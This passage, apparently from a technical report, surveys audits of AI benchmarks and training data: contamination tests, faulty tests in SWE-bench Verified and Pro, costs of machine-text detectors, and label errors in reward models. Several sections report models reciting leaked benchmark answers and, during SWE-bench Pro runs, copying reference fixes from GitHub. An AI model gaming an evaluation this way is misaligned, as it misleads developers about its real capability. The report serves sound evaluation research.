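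In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) developed a test that needs only the model's answers. The auditor has the model predict a token from a document twice, first from the preceding text alone and then with extracts from similar documents in the same dataset added in front. The extracts tend to improve the prediction if the document is new to the model and worsen it if the model has memorised the document. The score is the share of changed predictions that got worse. In a patent text that a small open model had trained on, the extracts improved two predictions and worsened 11, for a score of 11/13, or 0.85. In a patent text from 2025, which the model can't have seen, they improved ten and worsened one, for a score of 0.09.

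On 11 open models whose training data is known, a dataset from the training data outscored an unseen one 95% of the time. The figure was 60% for Min-K% and 73% for a recitation test, which gave the model 50 tokens and checked how much of the next 50 it reproduced. The unseen datasets were all newer than the models, though, so differences in age or subject may explain part of the 95% result.

The test did not work on the commercial models that Lau and colleagues tried. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as a chatbot would instead of continuing the text. Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models continued it, but text they had probably seen scored about the same as text from 2026. MMLU, an exam that has been on the web for years, scored no higher than the new text on any of the five models, although at least one of them had almost certainly seen it. Lau and colleagues suspect that strong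 models predict such familiar text so well that the extracts change almost nothing.

Testing a model on new items can show whether its benchmark score is too high without establishing what it has memorised. Scale AI wrote a new set of school mathematics problems, GSM1K, to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Ulurmak and Kurban report that some leading models did about equally well on both, while some versions of Phi and Mistral did noticeably worse on the new problems. The method depends on how closely the two sets match in difficulty, because a model will also score lower on harder problems.

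A successful recitation is the easiest result to interpret, if nobody could have guessed the text. A failed recitation is much weaker evidence, since a model can learn from a page without being able to repeat it. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning conceals the signs of earlier training on test items, and that training an advanced reasoning model on test items with worked reasoning leaves hardly any signs. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore recommend reporting "no contamination detected" as the result of one method with one kind of access, not as evidence that the training data was clean.

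### From SWE-bench to SWE-bench Verified

The best-known audits of a benchmark for both leakage and faulty grading examined SWE-bench, which researchers released in 2023 to test whether models can fix real software. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model gets an issue, a user's report of a problem, and the code from before the fix. It must then write a patch, a set of changes to the code. Hidden tests grade the patch. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and others check that everything else still works.

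These tests serve as an answer key. The programmer who originally solved the problem wrote them as part of that change, called the reference fix, to check that one solution. They reject correct patches if they are too strict and accept wrong ones if they are too lenient.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the first large review, conducted with SWE-bench's creators. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to examine 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how badly the issue was underspecified and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI excluded any task that received a 2 or 3 from even one developer, which removed 68.3% of them. It selected 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified, keeping as many of the hardest ones as possible. GPT-4o, run with the best available supporting software, solved 33.2% of these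 tasks, compared with 16% of the original benchmark.

The review checked thoroughly for tests that were too strict, but the developers had no rating scale for tests that accept wrong patches and could report them only in a free-text field. OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks, because the projects were public. A canary string in the benchmark's files would not have prevented this, since the fixes were online before the benchmark existed.

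### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026, progress on Verified had slowed, with the top score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, examined whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% the tests required details of one specific solution, in 18.8% they checked for features that the task description left out, and 5.1% had other faults.

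One of the faulty tasks, pylint-4551, concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a Python program. A user wanted the diagrams to include type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who solved this added a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, but the test file imports the function before running any tests. If a patch does the same work in a function with another name, the import fails and so does the patch, even if its diagrams are correct.

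Leakage is especially useful on tasks with unfair tests, because a model that has seen the reference fix may know a name that the tests require but the task description doesn't give. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly mention. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the web framework Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. Solving such a task doesn't always prove leakage, because a model may also guess the missing detail or work it out from nearby code, but the written reasoning makes those explanations unlikely here.

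To look for leakage more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's description, tests and reference fix, and 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and a second judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't supplied the answer itself.

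All three models recalled details of some tasks. Given part of one sentence from an issue, GPT-5.2-Chat produced the exact condition that the fix had added. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that another fix had changed, and quoted a comment from the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash Preview reproduced the new rule for valid usernames, and the line numbers where it belonged, from only a task's ID. The models may have learned these details from the benchmark or from the projects' public histories. Either way, the effect on the score is the same. These examples prove leakage, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many tasks the models could recite or how much their scores had risen as a result.

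OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

### What 59.4% means

OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. Unfair tests are probably less common among the 362 tasks it did not audit, because o3 could solve those.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) has since checked all 500 tasks for overly strict tests. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each task's description and tests and judged whether every reasonable correct patch would pass. A task was flagged only if both models judged its tests too strict. Among tasks that earlier human reviews or agents' results had settled, this method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the rest. It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks (23%), and correcting for both error rates barely changes that figure. The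 correction may be less reliable for borderline tasks, because the settled ones were mostly clear cases.

The results also depend heavily on which tasks are chosen. The two judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best systems had solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those systems had solved.

OpenAI's own categories of unfair tests cover about 75 tasks, compared with the 117 that Aggarwal and Hu flagged. OpenAI never published its verdicts on individual tasks, as Ganhotra (2026) complains in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how many of the 117 are among the 362 unaudited tasks.

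Aggarwal and Hu then checked their flags by running code. Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the tests of the flagged tasks, and the researchers regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the fix itself. Of these, 61% passed the looser tests. Loosening any test lets more patches pass, so for comparison they also had Claude loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% passed those. If every newly accepted patch on the flagged tasks were correct, each of the 30 best systems would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or 7 to 12 percentage points. The true gain is probably smaller, because some of the looser tests may accept wrong patches.

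### What an audit of failures misses

An auditor who studies only failed patches can find overly strict tests, because they reject correct patches, but may never see lenient tests, because they accept wrong ones.

Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 tasks, but overly strict tests have rejected 50 of its correct patches and lenient tests have accepted 60 wrong ones. The model has therefore solved 390 tasks, or 78%. An auditor who reviews only the failures will find the 50 rejected patches and raise the score from 80% to 90%, making it less accurate than before the audit.

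Lenient tests are common in SWE-bench Verified, partly because the grading runs only the test files that the original programmer changed, and a patch can break something that those files don't check. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) gives an example from SymPy, a mathematics program that wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates. Some patches passed the tests but, unlike the reference fix, no longer raised the error properly where it was needed.

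In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases systematically. They generated tests for code that the existing tests didn't reach. They also created plausible but wrong patches and wrote tests to catch them. This strengthened the tests for half the tasks in Verified. About a fifth of the previously passing patches from the top 30 systems now failed. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. Some of the new tests could be too strict, but the drop of more than 16 points is larger than the greatest gain Aggarwal and Hu found from loosening strict tests. The old score may well have been too high overall, at least for the leading system, although OpenAI's audit alone would suggest it was too low.

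As with answer keys, checking a random sample of the passes reduces this bias. Reading the tests may not be enough to judge these passes, because a missing check is harder to notice than an unreasonable one. Writing new tests, or trying to get a wrong patch accepted, takes longer but gives stronger evidence.

### SWE-bench Pro, the recommended replacement

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) released *SWE-Bench Pro* through Scale AI in September 2025. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages. People wrote a list of requirements for each task, meant to tell models about details that the tests check. Before recommending Pro, OpenAI looked for leakage in it with the same method it had used earlier. It found fewer and milder cases, and no model could recite a complete fix. This was encouraging but weak evidence. Two months later, as Ganhotra notes, OpenAI stated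 in a footnote to GPT-5.5's score on Pro that AI companies had seen evidence of memorisation.

Criticism of the tests came even sooner. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post from the day after OpenAI's announcement, reported an audit of 100 random tasks, carried out with Claude's help. The most common problem it found was lenient tests, which is plausible because the audit didn't select tasks that models had failed. One task had tests that required a wrong answer. The program Flipt had an "is not one of" operator that mistakenly did the same as "is one of". Its developers later corrected the mistake, but the benchmark uses the tests from before the correction. Those tests pass only if the program treats 3 as being in a list containing only 5, 3.14159 and 4.

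In July 2026 OpenAI published its own audit of SWE-bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Coding agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task.

The agent review classified 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the benchmark) and the engineers classified 249 (34.1%). OpenAI summarised this as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of Pro, five months after making it. In 74% of cases, the engineers agreed with the faults the agents had identified, and they found several faults in the same task more often than the agents did. The two reviews differed most over lenient tests, which the engineers considered the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in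 4.1%.

OpenAI concludes that the agent review was cautious. The agents' count may also be lower because they could run tests and look through each project's code, where they might find a convention that resolved an apparent ambiguity. The engineers started from the task description, the tests and the reference fix. They formed a first opinion before seeing the automated analysis but could use it afterwards, so their final verdicts were not fully independent of it. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both totals omit any faulty tasks among them.

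Some models also found answers online during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings after catching models copying solutions from the projects' histories. This differs from the usual leakage because the answer need not have been in the training data, so methods for detecting leakage won't find it. An auditor can find it in the record of what the model did and fix it by rerunning the test without internet access.

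### The reply from Pro's makers

Scale AI responded with a revised benchmark in October 2026. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report that they reviewed all 731 tasks, repaired 391 and removed 89. The 480 repaired or removed tasks are 66% of the benchmark, far more than OpenAI's estimate of 30%, but about half of them had defects in the grading software or its setup. Excluding those and a few miscellaneous cases leaves 212 tasks, or 29%. This is close to OpenAI's estimate, although the two teams classified faults differently and may not have found the same tasks faulty.

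The most common fault in the tasks themselves was a requirement that the tests enforced but the instructions omitted. Scale usually added the requirement to the instructions and left the tests unchanged. For example, one task involves listing the applications on a Mac. Models reported "Sample.app", as the instructions seemed to require, but the tests accepted only "Sample". Once the instructions specified removing the ".app" ending, all five systems in the comparison solved the task. Such a repair also reduces the benefit of leakage, because a model no longer needs to recall the reference fix to meet the tests' requirements.

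After each substantial repair, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix had to solve the repaired task from the new instructions alone. This is a good check for overly strict tests, but it can't show whether the tests would accept a wrong solution. Dan and colleagues found lenient tests in only 34 tasks (4.7% of the benchmark), about half the share that OpenAI's engineers reported, and removed all but one of those tasks. The best system now solves 99.4% of the revised tasks, and part of that score could still come from wrong patches that nobody has caught.

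The revised benchmark blocks internet access while a model works, after one model copied reference fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks. Without access to GitHub, it solved only 237 of them. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that blocking access doesn't stop a model from using fixes it memorised in training, since all the fixes are older than the models.

OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. That would make leakage less likely, at least at first, but would not guarantee clear instructions. DeepSWE's task descriptions were written from scratch, but *TestJack* (2026) classifies 29 of the 113 as underspecified. An ambiguous description matters less if the official tests accept both readings, as they do in one case where it is unclear whether a text window should scroll automatically.

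## What an audit costs and how to sample

The cost of an audit can include running a detector, expert review, reconstructing records that nobody kept, and repeating work that relied on bad data. Developers should estimate each cost separately. A model can read a document for three cents, but if it flags the document, a person may need an hour to check the flag.

### The price of running a detector

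Desai and colleagues calculated that checking 1,000 documents with GPT-6.1 Sol costs $27 at standard December 2026 prices. Pangram 4.1 charges 5 cents per 100 words, or $376 for 1,000 documents. The documents averaged 751 words, or about 1,000 tokens, so a pretraining corpus of 15 trillion tokens would contain about 15 billion documents of that length.

| Detector | 1,000 documents | 10,000 documents | 15 billion documents |
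|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4.1 | $376 | $3,760 | $5.6 billion |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $195 | $1,950 | $2.9 billion |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $27 | $270 | $405 million |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, batch price | $12.52 | $125 | $188 million |
| GPT-6 Luna, batch price | $0.75 | $7.50 | $11 million |

The batch price is a discounted rate for jobs that can wait. Nobody would pay exactly the amounts in the last column, since a customer with 15 billion documents would negotiate a lower price and a developer that owns the model would pay only for computing. But even after a 90% discount, Pangram would charge more than half a billion dollars.

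A cheap model is a poor choice if it flags too many human documents. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash costs about $2 per 1,000 documents, or roughly $36 million for the whole corpus, and it wrongly flagged 2.15% of human texts in Desai and colleagues' test. If 0.5% of the corpus, or 75 million documents, were machine-written, the model would also flag about 320 million human documents at that rate.

### What a sample can settle

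A developer who only wants to know how much of a corpus a detector would flag can check a random sample. If the detector flags a share $q$ of $n$ documents, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

With a sample of 10,000 documents, the margin of error is at most one percentage point, which occurs when the detector flags half of them. If it flags 10%, the margin is 0.6 points. The size of the corpus hardly matters, so a sample that costs $270 to check with Sol or $3,760 with Pangram is as informative about a corpus of 15 billion documents as about one of 15 million.

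The sampling margin applies to the share of pages flagged, and the share that is machine-written is less certain because the detector makes mistakes. Pew Research Center's detector flagged 10% of 10,000 pages from July 2026. Correcting for the detector's errors raises this to about 13%. That change is five times the sampling margin, and a larger sample would not have reduced it.

For old text, a margin of one percentage point is also too wide. In the earlier example, 0.5% of the documents in a corpus are machine-written, and the detector, with a 1% false-positive rate, flags 1.48%. If the auditor measures the flagged share and the false-positive rate on 10,000 documents each, the corrected estimate is 0.5% with a margin of about 0.3 points. These measurements cost $540 with Sol. They are precise enough to show that the share is small, but not to show whether it has doubled since the last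 audit.

Small parts of a corpus need their own samples. A language with 1.5 million documents, or 0.01% of the corpus, would contribute only about one document to a random sample of 10,000. Checking 10,000 documents in each of 100 languages would cost $27,000 with Sol, a small fraction of the cost of a full scan. Detectors are also less reliable outside English, which is a harder problem than the cost.

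Auditing a sample doesn't clean the rest of the corpus. If the auditor finds 50 machine-written documents in a sample of 10,000, the developer can delete those 50, but about 75 million others remain in the corpus. A sample can show which sources or crawl dates have the highest shares of machine-written documents. The developer can then drop those sources or dates, or run a detector on them alone.

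### Where small open detectors fit

Removing individual documents requires a detector cheap enough to run on all of them. ProseLens, a small detector that anyone can download, costs about $0.0005 per document of roughly 1,050 words, according to *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026). At that price, checking 15 billion documents would cost at most $7.5 million, or about twice that without the researchers' temporary computing discount. On average over 19 tests each, ProseLens caught 98.9% of fully machine-written documents and wrongly flagged 0.7% of human-written ones. The open version of Pangram caught 81.8% and wrongly flagged 0.2%.

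Results vary widely around these averages. ProseLens flagged almost none of about 10,000 web pages collected before ChatGPT, but 11.3% of the human texts in the DetectRL-X benchmark. An auditor therefore has to set the threshold on human documents similar to those in the corpus, and a low false-positive rate requires many of them. Rajendhran and colleagues set a threshold only if they expected it to produce at least 25 false positives on their 80,000 calibration documents. By that rule, a false-positive rate of 0.1% requires 25,000 human documents, and 0.01% requires 250,000.

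Training ProseLens cost only $710 because the researchers used a million documents from an existing dataset that an older version of Pangram had already labelled. Labelling them with Pangram 4.1 today would cost about $525,000 at the standard price. Because ProseLens was trained on Pangram's labels, it may have learned some of Pangram's mistakes.

*On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) measured two detectors that need no labelled examples. They processed about 19 and 27 news texts per second on one NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip. At those speeds, 1,000 such chips would take six to nine days to process 15 billion documents, and longer if the documents were longer than the news texts.

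A developer can combine the two approaches by running a small detector on every document and a stronger model only on those it flags. If 0.5% of the 15 billion documents were machine-written, ProseLens would flag about 1.2% of the corpus, or 180 million documents, and fewer than half of the flags would be correct. Checking them with Sol would add about $5 million at the standard price, bringing the total to around $12 million instead of $405 million. A human-written document would be removed only if both detectors misclassified it, but machine-written documents that ProseLens missed would stay in the corpus.

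Pew's study saved money the same way, but its purpose was to check the open detector. It ran the commercial version on only 62,370 of the 490,000 pages. At 750 words a page and today's standard price, that subset would cost about $23,000, and the full set would cost about $184,000.

### Counting expert reviews

The main expense in auditing a benchmark is usually human labor. To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three developers rate each of 1,699 tasks, for a total of 5,097 reviews. In its February 2026 re-audit, at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks, for at least 828 reviews, and another team then verified any problem they reported. The Decoder reports that 286 SWE-bench Pro tasks were flagged. If five engineers reviewed each one, as OpenAI describes, they produced 1,430 reviews.

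If a review takes an hour and costs $100 (both guesses), these audits would cost about $510,000, $83,000 and $143,000. Scoring 10,000 web pages with the most expensive detector in the table costs less than 40 such reviews.

Adding reviewers to a task makes the verdict on it more reliable, but it doesn't remove every fault and provides no information about tasks that nobody reads. *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide to the benchmark by the research group Epoch AI, mentions an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks were still faulty after three reviews each. The re-audit found a larger share, but it examined only 138 tasks.

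### Defects outside the flagged list

Reviewing only flagged items can miss almost half of the defects. Land and Bikel's method, which compares the answers of many models, flagged 874 of 19,164 benchmark items. Of the flagged items, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, as did 3% of the rest. The flagged items therefore include about 708 defects, but even at the lower rate, the other 18,290 items include about 549, or 44% of the total.

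These figures rest on GPT-5.4's verdicts, not human review, and the 3% is rounded. If the unrounded rate is between 2.5% and 3.5%, then 39% to 47% of the defects are in items that weren't flagged. An auditor who reviewed only the flagged items and assumed the rest were sound would report a defect rate of 3.7%, when the true rate is about 6.6%.

To estimate the true rate without reading everything, the auditor takes a random sample from each group and weights the results by the groups' sizes:

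$$\hat p = W_F\,\hat p_F + W_U\,\hat p_U$$

Here $W_F$ and $W_U$ are the shares of all items that are flagged and unflagged (4.6% and 95.4%), and $\hat p_F$ and $\hat p_U$ are the defect rates reviewers find in the two samples. If they find 81% and 3%, the estimate is 0.046 × 81% + 0.954 × 3%, or about 6.6%. Statisticians call this a stratified estimate.

Its margin of error depends on $n_F$ and $n_U$, the numbers of flagged and unflagged items that reviewers read:

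$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{W_F^2\,p_F(1-p_F)}{n_F}+\frac{W_U^2\,p_U(1-p_U)}{n_U}}$$

For a fixed number of reviews, the margin is smallest when

$$\frac{n_F}{n_U} = \frac{W_F\sqrt{p_F(1-p_F)}}{W_U\sqrt{p_U(1-p_U)}}$$

This rule assigns more reviews to groups that are large or whose items are hard to predict. Here the ratio is 0.018 to 0.163, so about one review in ten should go to a flagged item. The table compares the results of different ways of dividing 1,000 reviews, assuming one review per item and reviewers who make no mistakes.

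| Flagged items read | Unflagged items read | Defects found | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 874 (the whole list) | 126 | 712 | ±2.8 points |
| 500 | 500 | 420 | ±1.4 points |
| 99 (the rule) | 901 | 107 | ±1.1 points |
| 46 (no stratification) | 954 | 66 | ±1.5 points |

The division that best estimates the defect rate finds few defects, while reading the whole list finds the most but estimates the rate poorly. A developer who wants to repair the benchmark should start with the list, because even its less suspicious half has many defects. Land and Bikel report that 92.7% of the top 437 items were defective, which implies about 69% for the other 437, compared with 3% outside the list.

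A developer who needs both repairs and a good estimate can review the whole list of flagged items and then enough unflagged items to reach the desired margin of error. A margin of one percentage point requires about 1,020 unflagged items. That brings the total to 1,890 reviews, a tenth of what a full review would need. The reviewers would find around 740 of the 1,257 defects. More than 500 would remain, but the developer would know roughly how many and could decide whether to continue.

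The rule requires a guess at the two defect rates, and a small pilot can mislead. If 3% of unflagged items are defective, reviewers who read 50 of them have a 22% chance of finding no defects. Entering that zero in the formula would assign all further reviews to flagged items. It is safer to assume the highest rate that the pilot hasn't ruled out. When reviewers find no defects in $n$ items, this is roughly $3/n$, or 6% here.

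Sampling the unflagged tasks would have added little to the cost of OpenAI's SWE-bench Pro audit. Five reviews for each of 100 tasks drawn at random from the 445 unflagged ones would have meant 500 more reviews, about a third on top of those for the flagged tasks. OpenAI could then have estimated how common problems were in the part of the benchmark it left unexamined.

### Using a model to decide what people read

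In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the number of items that people have to read. FOLIO and MALLS are datasets that pair English sentences with translations into first-order logic, a formal language for statements such as "every student owns a book". Developers use them to test whether models can do this translation. FOLIO's translations were written at least partly by people, and those in MALLS by GPT-4.

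The researchers first had two reviewers with training in logic check 275 FOLIO items and 100 MALLS items. Each reviewer took half of the items and then checked the other's half. They disagreed about whether the original translation was right in 9.1% of FOLIO items and 7% of MALLS items. After settling these cases by discussion, they judged 42.5% of the FOLIO translations and 42% of the MALLS translations wrong, although the MALLS developers had described those 100 items as checked by people. The FOLIO rate would be lower per sentence, because 73 of the items are stories of about six sentences, and one bad sentence makes the whole story count as wrong.

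In 29 of the 117 wrong FOLIO translations, the formula broke the rules of the notation, for example with mismatched brackets. The other 88 formulas were well formed but had the wrong meaning. A program can find most notation errors at almost no cost, so it makes sense to run one before paying reviewers.

To prioritise items for human review, Brunello and colleagues gave a language model each sentence, the meanings of the logical symbols and the existing formula. The model had to label the formula "yes" if it was right, "no" if it was wrong, and "?" if the model was unsure or the sentence was ambiguous. For every "no" or "?", it also had to propose a better formula. Reviewers would start with the items that had unusable outputs, then read those labelled "?", "no" and finally "yes".

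With Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, 90% of the formulas were right after people had reviewed about 20% of FOLIO or 5% of MALLS. If people had started with the original formulas and reviewed them in random order, they would have needed to read 76% of either dataset. The figure follows from the share $a$ that is right at the start. Reviewing a share $h$ in random order raises accuracy to $a + (1-a)h$, so reaching 90% requires

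$$h = \frac{0.9-a}{1-a}$$

Much of the saving comes from the model's rewriting, though, and only part from the order in which people read the items. In MALLS, 58% of the original formulas were right. Correcting 5% of the items by hand could raise that to at most 63%, so the model's corrections must account for at least 27 percentage points of the improvement. Nobody had checked most of those corrections at that stage, which may be acceptable for training data but is risky for an answer key.

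The experiment also assumed a reviewer who immediately corrects every error. Real reviewers disagree, as the two in this study did, and getting a third opinion on every disputed item adds to the cost. When the researchers ran the method on 213 student exercises whose formulas were all correct, it introduced errors into up to 5% of them. A developer with a mostly correct dataset could therefore do more harm than good by accepting the model's changes without review. Brunello and colleagues recommend first using a small calibration set to check that the model rarely rejects correct formulas.

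After the full human review, Gemma's accuracy rose from 50.9% to 74.2% on FOLIO and from 66% to 86% on MALLS. Correcting the wrong formulas may explain only part of the gain, because the models in the second test also received corrected definitions of the symbols.

### Missing records and repeated work

A developer who has kept each model's answer to each question can search for wrong answer keys again whenever a new model appears, with little extra work. Land and Bikel have published their models' answers for this purpose. If they had kept only the total scores, repeating the analysis would mean collecting about 2.4 million answers, one from each of 114 models to each of 20,986 items.

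Some records can't be recovered, such as the identities of annotators in an old preference dataset, so the auditor has to collect new labels. In the earlier example of this method, new labels matched a chatbot's choices in 65% of pairs and old ones in 68%, which suggested that annotators had outsourced 10% of the old choices to the chatbot. But with 1,000 new labels, the margin of error on the 65% is three points, so the outsourced share could be anything from zero to 20%. With 10,000, the range is 7% to 13%. At $1.30 per pair, a low estimate for crowdworkers, 10,000 labels cost $13,000, plus the cost of supervision.

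The cost of repeating downstream work depends on how the data was used. Grading stored answers with a corrected key costs almost nothing. Retraining a small model can also be cheap, as the $710 for ProseLens shows, but retraining a large one can be prohibitively expensive.

### Repairing data or replacing it

The $1.30 figure comes from *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), which compares the costs of human and machine-made preference pairs. The paper derives it from an earlier project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for about 39,000 to 45,000 samples. For a machine-made pair, one small open model wrote both responses and a larger model chose between them. Each pair cost 1 cent for general helpfulness and 2 cents for summaries.

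If checking a pair costs as much as buying a new one at these prices, each defect costs about $1.60 to find when 81% of the flagged pairs are defective, as in Land and Bikel's benchmarks. Among unflagged pairs with a 3% defect rate, each costs $43 to find. For training data, it is therefore cheaper to discard the flagged pairs and buy new ones than to check them, and searching the unflagged pairs is rarely worthwhile. Benchmark items are harder to replace because every new item makes the scores less comparable with older ones.

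Machine-made pairs appear to be even better value for money. Banerjee and colleagues trained three open models with seven or eight billion parameters on equal budgets of human and machine-made data, and had another language model compare the trained models' responses with reference responses. Machine-made data did at least as well as human data at every matched budget. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars' worth, and adding more hardly helped and sometimes hurt. Human data matched it on helpfulness only at $13,000, for just two of the three models, and never matched it on summaries.

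Training on a small amount of human data could even make a model worse. Qwen-2.5-7B's summaries beat the reference 41% of the time before training and only 20% after training on 230 human pairs. Getting back to the starting level took about 6,000 pairs, which cost $7,800. Spending 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human pairs and the rest on machine-made ones usually gave worse results than using the better source alone.

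A language model judged all these comparisons, and it may share some preferences with the model that labelled the machine-made pairs. On helpfulness, it agreed with one human judge in 72% of 50 comparisons and with another in 76%, while the two humans agreed with each other in 80%. This is reassuring, but the sample is small and both human judges were among the study's authors.

Cheap machine-made labels may work as well as human ones for replacing labels that were simply wrong. But if annotators secretly copied their choices from a chatbot, the replacements have to come from paid human annotators, because learning what people prefer requires human labels.

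Cheap cleaning can also fail to fix a dataset. In the study, models trained on one widely used human dataset performed much worse than models trained on another, and neither removing duplicates nor restricting the subjects closed the gap. These steps don't check whether the labellers chose the right response, so relabelling a sample would be a sensible test before a developer pays to repair or replace the whole dataset.

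## When a reward model must be retrained

A developer who finds bad labels in preference data doesn't always have to replace the reward model trained on them. Some errors barely change how the model ranks responses, while others that are just as common reverse the ranking.

### How label errors change the reward

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the rewards of two responses, $r_A$ and $r_B$, into the probability that people prefer A:

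$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal rewards mean a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 in A's favour means 73%. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over all pairs, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. If a share $q$ of the labels favours A, the best fit is

$$r_A - r_B = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

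Response A therefore gets the higher reward if more than half of the labels favour it, whoever produced them.

Suppose 45% of people prefer A, and 30% of the labels are bad. If the bad labels are random flips, A's share of the labels is 0.7 × 45% + 0.3 × 55%, or 48%. If they come from a chatbot that picks A 85% of the time, A's share is 0.7 × 45% + 0.3 × 85%, or 57%.

| Labels | Share favouring A | $r_A - r_B$ | Higher reward |
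|---|---|---|---|
| All sound | 45% | −0.20 | B |
| 30% flipped at random | 48% | −0.08 | B |
| 30% copied from the chatbot | 57% | +0.28 | A |

Randomly flipping a fraction $f$ of the labels multiplies the distance from 50% by $1-2f$, so random flips can reverse the order only if they affect more than half of the labels. The chatbot can produce a tie with only 12.5% of the labels.

Random flips still reduce B's share, from 5 points above 50% to 2 points above. The number of labels needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of its size, so the developer needs about 2,400 labels instead of 380. The reward difference also shrinks from 0.20 to 0.08. In reinforcement learning, developers usually weigh the reward against a penalty for differing from the original model, so smaller reward differences have less effect on the trained model.

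The example assumes that flips are equally likely in both directions, that labels are plentiful, and that the annotators who used the chatbot would otherwise have chosen like everyone else. A and B stand for recognisable kinds of response, such as long and short ones, because a reward model is rarely trained on the same pair many times. If the chatbot's choices followed no pattern that the reward model could learn, they would act more like random noise. Strong preferences are also harder to reverse than weak ones. If only 20% of people preferred A, the same chatbot labels would raise its share to 39.5%, and B would keep the higher reward.

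### What happened when developers cleaned the data and retrained

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Skywork AI cleaned a large collection of public preference pairs. In each of eight rounds, human annotators checked some pairs, and a group of language models then judged similar pairs, using the human-checked ones as examples. To measure the benefit, the team trained reward models on different versions of the roughly one million pairs collected in these rounds.

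| Training data after eight rounds | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Original labels | 72.2 |
| Only pairs whose labels passed the check | 79.0 |
| The same, plus failed pairs with their labels reversed | 83.0 |
| Only pairs that passed a check by models alone | 74.2 |
| The same, plus failed pairs with their labels reversed | 74.5 |

Reversing the failed labels added four points when people had guided the check, but almost nothing when they hadn't. A separate test may explain the difference. People agreed with 92% of the reversals chosen by reward models trained on the checked data, but with only 57% to 61% of those chosen by Skywork's 2024 reward models. A developer relying on the Skywork models would have wrongly reversed about four labels for every six it fixed.

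Human checking helped mainly when the annotators had support. In a smaller experiment that started from a score of 71.0, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised it to 71.4. That gain is within the noise, because the sets of pairs compared differed by up to 0.6 points. Annotators who also had written guidance for each pair, a search engine and chatbots raised the score to 74.2. Although the rules forbade relying entirely on a model, labels made with a chatbot's help are still a poor replacement for ones that annotators had secretly copied from a chatbot.

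An earlier Skywork project achieved smaller gains by selecting pairs. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, cut 378,000 pairs to about 80,000, mostly by subject and by another reward model's scores for the responses. The RewardBench score rose from 91.8 to 92.5 for the reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 92.6 to 93.8 for the one built on Gemma 2 27B. More filtering, by hand and with several language models, left 66,000 pairs and raised the scores to 94.9 and 96.3. The team did not release these two models, partly because it couldn't tell whether they were better overall or only better at RewardBench.

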